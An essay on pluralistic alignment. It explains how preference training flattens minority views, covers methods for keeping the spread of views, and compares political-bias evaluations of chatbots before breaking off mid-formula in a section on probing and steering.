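Suppose a user asks whether to take in her frail father. Reply A says yes, reply B says no, and 60% of raters prefer A. The scores that fit these ratings best make the formula equal 0.6, so

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

At this point the minority view is still represented, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 60–40 split. The next step removes it, because an assistant that only maximizes its reward always gives A, and would do the same if A had won by 51 to 49.

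Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, meaning the probabilities the assistant gave each reply before this step. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

new share ∝ starting share × e^(r/β).

For an assistant that starts out giving A and B equally often, the results are:

| Penalty strength β | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
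| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At β = 1, the assistant matches the raters only if it starts out giving A and B equally often. If it had started by giving A 80% of the time, it would end at 86%. A strong penalty also preserves bad replies. At β = 1 and with an even start, a reply that raters reject nine times out of ten would still appear one time in ten. Removing it takes a smaller β, which also removes B.

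The reward gap also doesn't show who disagrees. The same gap could arise if everyone leaned slightly towards A, or if 60% of raters felt strongly that children should take in their parents and 40% felt strongly that they shouldn't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity.

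Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10. On average users gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the reward model scores the reply without the information higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons between replies can always rank them by average benefit, however many comparisons it gets, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

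They also prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Raters can manipulate this rule. Suppose 60% of them rank three replies in the order "yes", "it depends", "no", and the other 40% prefer "it depends", then "yes", then "no". "Yes" scores 80% and "it depends" scores 70%. If the 40% pretend to like "yes" least, "yes" falls to 60% and "it depends" comes first with 70%.

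### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, replaces each reply's single score with a range of scores. In one version, the reward model gives each reply a mean, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. A 60% win rate only requires the fraction to be about 0.25, which fits a small gap with little spread or a large gap with a lot of it. The method therefore needs comparisons with other replies to tell mild preferences from a real split.

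Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH, the Anthropic dataset, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They didn't give the reward model labels showing which standard the raters had used. Differences between the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% when it trained on both. The method had therefore detected the conflict between the two standards without those labels.

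A developer can use the ranges to avoid divisive replies by choosing the reply with the highest score near the bottom of its range. If reply A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, the lowest 1% of its scores fall below about −3.7. If reply B has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2, its cutoff is about 0.03, so the developer would choose B despite its lower mean. In the HH test, the standard reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A second version of the new method, using this cautious rule, cut that to 13.4% and lost only two points of accuracy on helpfulness. Without the rule, both versions did worse than the standard model.

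However, the rule favors a reply that nobody strongly dislikes. Such a reply is cautious but not necessarily pluralistic, because it may be bland and leave out what both sides care about. The method is more useful for keeping minority views as a way to find the questions that divide raters.

Another remedy is to give the reward model each rater's group as an input. Suppose the 60% preference for A came from equal numbers of raters in North, where 90% preferred A, and South, where 30% did. The reward gap is then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for North and ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 for South. Even an assistant that only maximizes reward would now give A to someone from North and B to someone from South. But it would always give B in South, where 30% prefer A, so the minority's preference is still lost within each group. Someone also has to specify which group applies.

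Wu and Bodhwani list several methods for training a model to keep differences of view. PlurVA-LLM conditions on country, using data from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, and DVMap links demographic facts to values. Group Preference Optimization learns from each group's feedback, and Suh and colleagues say it can predict a new group's opinions from a few examples. PAL infers hidden components from the ratings and needs no group labels. Wu and Bodhwani warn that such a component may predict ratings well without corresponding to any real community, so researchers should check whether it reappears in new samples and ask people whether its label fits.

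### Training on the shares themselves

To match a population, a developer can train the model directly on poll percentages instead of using rewards. Suh and colleagues did this with SubPOP, their collection of American polls. Each training example names a group and a question, and the model gives a probability to each answer option. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), where P is the group's real percentages and Q is the model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two match, so the best output for South is 20% yes, 20% "it depends" and 60% no. If the target were only the most common answer, as in some earlier work, the best output would be 100% no. The loss also grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some of the group gave approaches zero, which discourages the model from dropping rare views.

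Suh and colleagues trained four base models on 3,229 questions and tested them on polls about other topics. They measured Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers have to move along the scale to match the human ones. An even split across the answer options scored 0.178, and resampling the human respondents gave 0.031, roughly the best score a model could get.

| Model | Best prompt without training | After training |
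|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

The gains carried over to questions from a different polling organization, where the largest model's distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. They also carried over to groups missing from SubPOP's training set. For age groups, training closed about 45% of the gap between the smallest model's prompted score and the human limit, almost the same share as for the groups in the training set.

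A model could improve in this way just by learning what Americans in general think. To check whether this had happened, Suh and colleagues compared the model's answers for each level of education with the real answers for every other level. People's opinions differ more as the gap in their education grows, and the trained model reproduced this pattern, while the untrained one did not. Training on a quarter of the questions gave about three-quarters of the improvement. More data would bring only slow improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much to reach 0.07.

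The result is a good predictor of American multiple-choice answers, which is some way from an assistant. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried something more general. They collected more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable outputs, including survey answers, ratings of chatbot replies, poems and draws from random distributions. Their training procedure works as follows:

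1. Pick a task, such as predicting one person's answers to a values survey.
2. Write a description of the task, followed by several of its inputs and outputs in random order. Leave out the description a fifth of the time.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and calculate the loss on the outputs only.
4. Adjust the weights and move on to another task, going through the data once.

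For the first output, the model has only the description to use, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers in proportion to how likely each one is. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. If Ruth's first three answers stress what children owe their parents, the model should assign a high probability, but not certainty, to the fourth doing the same.

Sorensen and colleagues applied this to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the results with the untouched base models and with the post-trained versions that the companies released. These are averages over the three families. The distance is Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target percentages on seven datasets that were not in the training data, and the other columns count the different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as listing items of a given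 kind:

| | Distance from target | Valid answers, from a description | Valid answers, with three examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary post-training | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Spectrum-tuned models matched the target percentages better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. This improvement is modest, but the tuning also raised the probability placed on valid answers from about half to over 90%.

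These models, however, generally do worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability, and they often fail to follow precise instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that being the best single-answer assistant and matching a whole distribution may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen builds on the method to predict individual people's judgments.

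### Combining models of different communities

Retraining is impossible for anyone who can reach a model only through a company's service, and expensive for everyone else. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, leave the main model as it is and attach smaller models to it. They trained six copies of Mistral 7B on different collections of text, covering left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these community models comments on the user's question, and what happens next depends on the aim:

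- For an Overton answer, the main model summarizes all the comments in one reply.
- For a steerable answer, the main model picks the comment that best fits the requested value or group and bases its reply on it.
- For a distributional answer, the main model works out the probability of each option once per comment, and the system takes a weighted average.

The system's replies covered more of the values on a reference list than those of the best alternative, by 28% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and by 50% with ChatGPT. Accuracy in giving an American group's most common survey answer rose from 45.6% to 50.8% for Llama and from 53.1% to 56.4% for ChatGPT. A developer can also add a model for another community later. Adding one trained on texts about African cultures reduced the distance from survey answers in Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, and adding one trained on texts about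 Asian cultures reduced it for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%.

But only 51% of the community models' comments were reflected in the final summaries, and about a third of the sentences contained material from no community, so a community can have its own model without influencing the summary. The system also predicted full distributions of answers poorly when Suh and colleagues tested it on American groups. It identified the most common answer more often than simple prompting did, but its distance from the groups' real answers was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for an even split across the options. They attribute this partly to the post-trained main model, which tends to put nearly all its probability on one option. The system's own tests support this explanation, since its predictions on national surveys were closer to the real answers when the main model was a base model.

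The weighted average in the distributional mode is a standard way to combine components:

P(y) = Σ α(k) × P(k, y)

P(k, y) is the probability that component k assigns to answer y, and the weights α add up to 1. Equal weights give the correct combined total because North and South have equal populations. If South had three times as many people as North, weights of 0.25 for North and 0.75 for South would give 32.5% yes, 20% "it depends" and 47.5% no.

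Equal weights are risky when the components are viewpoints because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting a perspective in two can increase its influence. Suppose a developer builds one component that always answers yes, one that always answers "it depends" and one that always answers no. With equal weights, each answer gets a third. The developer then notices that Ruth and Daniel say yes for different reasons and replaces the yes component with one for each of them. Yes now gets a half and each of the other answers gets a quarter, even though nobody has changed their mind.

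Weighting each component by its share of the population avoids this problem. If 45% of people say yes, 25% for Ruth's reason and 20% for Daniel's, the two components get weights of 0.25 and 0.20, and the total for yes stays at 45%. The developer has to know how common each viewpoint is, and the groups have to cover everyone without overlapping. A mixture of components for North, South and women would count northern women twice. A developer may still prefer equal weights to give small communities more influence, but should then fix the list of components in advance and shouldn't present the result as a forecast of opinion.

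Changing the weights in a mixture cannot add a view that every component lacks. For example, if the North component always answers "yes" and the South component always answers "no", every mixture of the two gives "it depends" 0%, even though a fifth of people in each region choose it.

### Whether post-training narrows the range of views

How much assistants need these remedies depends on what ordinary post-training removes, and researchers disagree about that. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82,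 which suggests that asking several companies' models is a poor way to collect a range of views.

Jiang and colleagues mention pretraining data, alignment and memorization as possible causes, but don't settle on one. One of their results points to preference training. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the ratings with the scores from six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers that people liked about equally on average, and for answers they disagreed about. If a reward model scores two equally popular answers differently, training will favor one of them even though people don't prefer it overall.

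Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores are much less striking than they look. The original paper compared them with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original paper, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The effect is real, but a good part of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

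In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* asked models for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label the metaphors in 2,150 of those answers and found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%, along with many rarer images. The two-group description was therefore inaccurate, but the answers still had little variety. In their own sample from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% of answers used a river, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the problem seems to persist in newer models.

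Neither paper measured how varied people's answers would be. Many human writers might also compare time to a river, a comparison at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also found that prompts can recover some variety. When they asked models to avoid the obvious metaphor or to write as a startling poet, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

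Lake and colleagues give a more reassuring account. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety has two causes. Post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, which a crude measure counts as variety, and it combines points that were scattered across several of the base model's answers into one longer answer. In an earlier version of the work, they describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

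The results in *Spectrum Tuning* only partly support this account. Base models do produce many invalid answers, and when given only a description of the task, they produced fewer different valid answers than the post-trained models. But with three examples of what was wanted, they produced about twice as many as the post-trained models (44 against 21). Because this count excludes invalid answers, quality control can't explain the whole loss of variety.

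Lake and colleagues' explanation, that the model gathers several views into one answer, also can't explain narrowing in answers as short as a survey response or a one-line metaphor. The evidence of narrowing is strongest for these short answers. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, the post-trained model was further from the target percentages than its base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The explanation fits long answers to open questions much better, and those are closer to what most people ask an assistant for.

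Post-training probably doesn't erase the views themselves. Post-trained models are often better than base models at stating how many people hold each opinion, as the first section's economic polls showed. And when Sorensen and colleagues started Spectrum Tuning from the post-trained models instead of the base models, the average distance from the target percentages was the same, 0.069. If ordinary post-training had destroyed the information, a fairly small amount of further training on other tasks should not have restored the match. More likely, the model still has the minority view available but almost never gives it unless asked.

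## Presenting several views in one answer

A user can ask a model for a minority view that it rarely gives unprompted, but only if she already knows the view exists. An answer that sets out several views removes that problem. Writing a good one takes more than listing opinions, as two invented answers to the question about frail parents show. The first is weak:

> People have different opinions about this. Some hold traditional values and believe children should take in their parents. Others feel that family comes first. Others would rather not take on the burden. In the end, it's a personal choice.

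The first two views are one view in different words. The third describes people who say no as their critics would. The answer gives no reasons, and it leaves alone the mistaken belief, common in South, that the law requires children to take in their parents. A better answer might be:

> The law doesn't require you to take in your mother, so this is a moral and practical question. Many people say yes because parents cared for their children and deserve care in return. Others say yes because they distrust care homes, and would change their minds if there were a good one nearby. People who say no often argue that someone with dementia needs trained staff, and that care at home falls mostly on daughters. Some want neighbors to share the work. It may help to ask yourself whether you would still feel you owed her a place if she were happy in a care home.

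### Steps towards a good answer

1. Find the views that people hold, including any that the standard survey options leave out.
2. Merge views that differ only in wording, but keep those that rest on different reasons apart.
3. State each view as the people who hold it would.
4. Show what the disagreement depends on and what would change each side's mind.
5. Mark the claims that the evidence has settled.

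Merging passages that express the same opinion is difficult for both models and people. For *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debating website Kialo and had GPT-4o expand each into five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments. They then joined several arguments into a paragraph and asked 12 models how many different opinions it contained. The best model was right 36% of the time, and people were right 44%. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high. One of these paragraphs had eight passages but only four opinions, because half the passages reworded the claim that schools enforce conformity and harm students' mental health.

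The models date from around the time of GPT-4o, so current ones may well do better. The low human score suggests that where one opinion ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgment. The models did much better at matching an argument to the opinion it came from (85% for the best, 91% for people), and they mostly erred by confusing similar opinions on the same side.

An answer can also mention every consideration and still leave out most perspectives. Majer and colleagues' study of book reviews measured coverage of both topics and perspectives, which it identified by grouping reviews that focused on similar mixtures of topics. When Gemini 2.5 wrote reviews in the role of many invented people, it covered 98% of the topics in human reviews but matched only 34% of the mixtures. A separate set of human reviews matched 98% of the mixtures. GPT-4.1 covered fewer topics than Gemini (66%)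 but matched more mixtures (50%).

The exact figures don't apply to a single answer with several views, because these were separate reviews and the researchers fixed the number of mixtures at five per book. But the same thing could happen in a single answer if a model mentioned duty, cost and dementia in every paragraph and weighed them the same way each time. Neither Ruth nor Daniel would then recognize their own thinking.

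The "ideological Turing test" checks whether an answer states a view as its holders would. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a model passes if it describes each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. The test needs human judges from each side, since only they can really say whether they recognize the description.

To mark settled facts, a model has to get them right, and models often get facts about elections wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

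### Equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, the model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair account of their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

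Stray concludes that a model's political influence should be judged by how people came to change their minds, rather than by the simpler standard that a model should never change anyone's political opinions. He takes the worry about influence seriously, citing an experiment from early 2024 in which talking with language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Developers could train a model to have no such effect, but the training would penalize every change of mind, including those that good evidence justifies, so the model might learn to hide facts or argue against the user.

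His standard can be read in two ways. Suppose that among people who say yes to taking in parents, 85% approve of answer A, 65% of answer B and 80% of answer C. Among those who say no, 50% approve of A, 65% of B and 70% of C. If approval has to be equal, B wins, although more people on both sides approve of C. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. On that reading C wins, because at least 70% of each side approves of it. The second reading seems better. It applies the rule of judging an answer by its lowest rating to groups instead of individual jurors.

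OvertonBench, the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, comes close to testing this standard, and models' low scores on it suggest that models from 2025 were far from meeting the standard. However, the number of viewpoints in OvertonBench varies with the question, while a survey of "each side" requires deciding the number of sides first.

Approval can also conflict with accuracy. If many people who say yes wrongly believe the law is on their side, correcting them may lower their approval of the answer. Stray offers his standard as a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", which allows correcting the mistake even if the answer scores lower.

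### Equal treatment of opposite requests

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as requests for essays defending Republican and Democratic health policy. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded whether each reply acknowledged the other side and whether the tested model refused.

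The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The ranking is a little unfair to GPT-5 and Gemini, which ran without standing instructions, while the Claude models ran with Anthropic's, which ask for even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models now score above 90%, so the test no longer separates them very well.

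The test is closer to a measure of steerable pluralism than of whether a model presents several views in one answer. It also requires that the model be equally steerable in both directions. A model could score 100% by writing a passionate one-sided essay for whichever side each user requested. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, but did so in only 46% of its replies.

The grading is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Models may agree more than people because they miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Nie and colleagues had models decide which side a paragraph mostly supported. Every model misjudged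 the same 34 paragraphs, 20 of which clearly conceded a point and then argued the opposite. This weakness could also affect models used as graders.

### Freedom from five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 grades a model's answers one at a time. The test has about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, with five versions of the question for each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without good reason. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

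The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to neutral questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The company's own reference answers didn't score 0, so part of any score reflects how strict the rubric is.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

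| Standard | What the tester compares | Who judges | A one-sided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum equal approval | People's ratings of one answer | People on each side | Loses the other side's approval |
| Paired requests | Two answers to opposite requests | A model | Can pass if its twin is just as one-sided |
| Five kinds of bias | One answer and a list of faults | A model | Loses points unless the user asked for one side |

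### What the companies want their models to do

Each company's test follows from a published document about how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default, which a business using Claude can turn off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. By default, Anthropic wants people of all political leanings to "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions. It should make the best case for most views if asked, and try to give several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

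The word "rightly" distinguishes this from Stray's standard, since people could approve of an answer that didn't deserve approval. The last phrase matters for the fifth step because it allows a moral consensus, as well as a factual one, to settle a question.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The company ties its bias test to the Spec's "Seeking the Truth Together" principle, which it describes as a commitment to keep ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. Objectivity is a clearer aim for a question about what the law requires than for one about whether children owe their parents care, and Stray rejects the term as too incoherent to be useful. In practice, the two companies ask for much the same behavior, which is balance unless someone requests otherwise.

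### Two tests with different pictures

Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked the models behind several chatbots more than two dozen American political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words. He marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. He also asked every question five times and had a model sort the replies. Its labels matched his in 98% of cases.

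OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's did so almost as often. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing social media company Gab promotes as conservative, argued for the left 12 times as often as for the right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI told the Post it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that few people use its products this way.

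The other test came from Sweden, before the parliamentary election of September 2026. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each combination had a neutral, positive and negative version, and six models received all of them, making 148,302 requests in total. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". Two people were to check a sample of its classifications, but they had not finished when the paper appeared.

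Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release on the study, sums up the result in its title. The Social Democrats, a center-left party and the country's largest, were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant. The model behind ChatGPT, the most one-sided in the American test, was the most balanced in the Swedish one. These are the numbers of proposals, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts in the neutral version fell into each category:

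| Model | Balanced or neutral | Support only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 |

Several differences in design probably explain the contrast.

The first is length. A Swedish answer could run to about 1,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a second side. Thirty words leave very little, although Gemini's results show that they can fit a clause for each side. The short limit therefore shows which arguments a model keeps when it can't include them all, and the same model might look balanced in a longer answer.

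The tests also count different things. Schaul counted answers with arguments from one side only. Bruinsma and colleagues averaged each model's texts on a proposal into a score from −2 (against) to +2 (for), then measured how far the scores were from each party's positions. A model can score near 0 by writing balanced texts, or by writing as many texts for a proposal as against it. It can also end up in the middle of the party system by siding with the left on taxes and the right on crime. DeepSeek counts as middle-ground even though most of its texts on 38 proposals gave one side only.

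The parties' positions are all −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, regardless of that party's ideology. This could explain part of the Social Democrats' small lead, especially for GPT.

Some of the neutral requests also favored one side. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording may be why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, but agreement with the wording can't explain Grok's results on gender. Grok tended to oppose a third legal gender (−0.46, against an average of +0.83 for the other models) and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92, against +0.79), so it leaned conservative whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

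Finally, the political middle differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and that Sweden is generally further left on taxes and welfare. The same opinions from a model could therefore count as left-wing in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

The two tests also used different versions of some models, and nobody has run one version through both designs, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. I suspect length and scoring matter most, because the location of the middle can't explain why GPT's texts became balanced.

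The leaning a model shows also depends on the kind of request. The Swedish models followed instructions to argue for or against a proposal in at least 83% of cases, so their default leaning is easy to override. Asking for a vote recommendation may reveal a preference that essays don't. According to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), chatbots tended to favor certain Danish parties when people asked whom to vote for.

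### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the US government. It requires models to be truthful about facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order covers only what federal agencies buy, so a company may still sell the public a chatbot with open political commitments.

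Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts and ask sellers for documents such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses. This guidance relies more on disclosure than on any common test.

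A rule about intentions is hard to enforce by looking at answers. As Schaul explains, a model can pick up a leaning from text on the internet or from the workers who rate its replies, without anyone at the company intending it. So neither one-sided nor balanced answers would prove whether a developer had complied.

The order has probably affected what companies publish. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's release of its test to the administration's campaign. An effect on the models is less evident, since most of the models the Post tested leaned left almost a year after the order. Some Democrats fear that companies will tilt their models to the right to please the government.

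### False balance

An answer creates false balance when it presents two positions as equally well supported but they aren't. For example, in the Post's test, Gemini gave arguments on both sides when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest.

Settling the facts first and saying how many people hold each view would partly fix this. If 80% of people want the state to pay for home nurses, one paragraph for and one against would suggest an even split, and giving the figure would correct that. But opinion figures don't help with conquest, which is mainly a moral question. Anthropic's reference to moral consensus would let a model treat that question as settled, but someone would have to say what the consensus is.

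The tests can make the problem worse. Anthropic's grader checks whether both replies in a pair give equally strong evidence. If the evidence favors one side, a model will score higher by exaggerating the weaker case than by presenting it honestly. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy in its constitution, but accuracy isn't one of the three things the test measures.

### No neutral list of views

Schaul reports that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is also a position and tends to help the stronger side. Choosing which views to list and deciding what counts as reasonable are also political acts. Bruinsma and colleagues add that neutrality has several meanings, some incompatible. The five-fault test and the paired test illustrate this. A persuasive essay that ends by criticizing its own argument may look fairer when judged alone, but it would make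 the pair uneven if the opposite essay had no such ending.

I find this objection convincing against any claim to be completely neutral, but less convincing against a claim that one answer is fairer than another. Even if no list is perfectly neutral, the better answer at the start of this section is fairer than the weak one, and people who say no could confirm that.

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested letting users personalize the model instead, because "neutral" means different things to different people. This would satisfy more users, but it would also let them stop seeing the views that a plural answer is supposed to show them.

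### Evasion of judgment

A daughter who has to decide by Friday may feel that a survey of opinion avoids her question. She could also suspect that the model is favoring one option through the order and length of the views, which would be worse than openly recommending it.

Chatbots have good reasons for restraint in politics. A chatbot talks with millions of people, so even a small push in one direction could matter in an election. Anthropic compares the restraint it wants with that of most professionals who deal with the public. People also seem to like restraint. In the study that supplied the Post's questions, 10,000 Americans rated models' answers and preferred neutral ones even to those that matched their own party. But these ratings show what people enjoy reading, and an answer they liked less might inform them better.

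These reasons are weaker for a family decision, where the user has asked for help and knows facts that the model can ask about. An answer that presents several views can still help her decide if it connects each view to her circumstances. If her mother has dementia and there is a good care home in the next street, the model can tell her that the case for having her mother move in with her depends almost entirely on what she thinks she owes her mother, and leave that judgment to her.

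## Finding perspectives inside the network and in its reasoning

Readers can't tell from a balanced answer about elder care whether the model inferred that the daughter comes from South, or whether that inference affected which view it put first. Researchers look for evidence of both in a model's activations and in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

### How probing and steering work

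Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for American politicians' ideology inside three small chat models from 2023. They examined attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The version of Llama 2 they used has 1,024 of them. The procedure was:

1. Write a prompt for each of 552 politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. The prompt asks for a statement by the politician and breaks off after "said that".
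2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations of every head.
3. For each head, fit a linear probe. This gives every activation a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the politician's ideology score. Political scientists calculate these scores from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).
4. Fit the probe on half of the politicians and test it on the other half.

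Linear probes on the best head in each model put the unseen politicians in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. More flexible probes did hardly any better, so a single direction in a head's activations seems to capture most of the head's information about ideology. Without retraining, the linear probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had learned something more general than a list of politicians' scores.

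Suppose a head has only two activations, and a probe for telling North from South gives them the weights 0.6 and −0.8. If a letter produces the activations 1 and 2, the probe's reading is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, which stands for South. To steer the model towards North, a researcher adds a multiple of the weights to the activations. Adding the weights twice gives 2.2 and 0.4, and the reading becomes +1. To remove the direction, the researcher adds just enough to bring the reading to zero, which gives 1.6 and 1.2. These activations may still carry information that the probe doesn't measure.

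Kim and colleagues steered their models with the formula

new activations = old activations + α × σ × θ,

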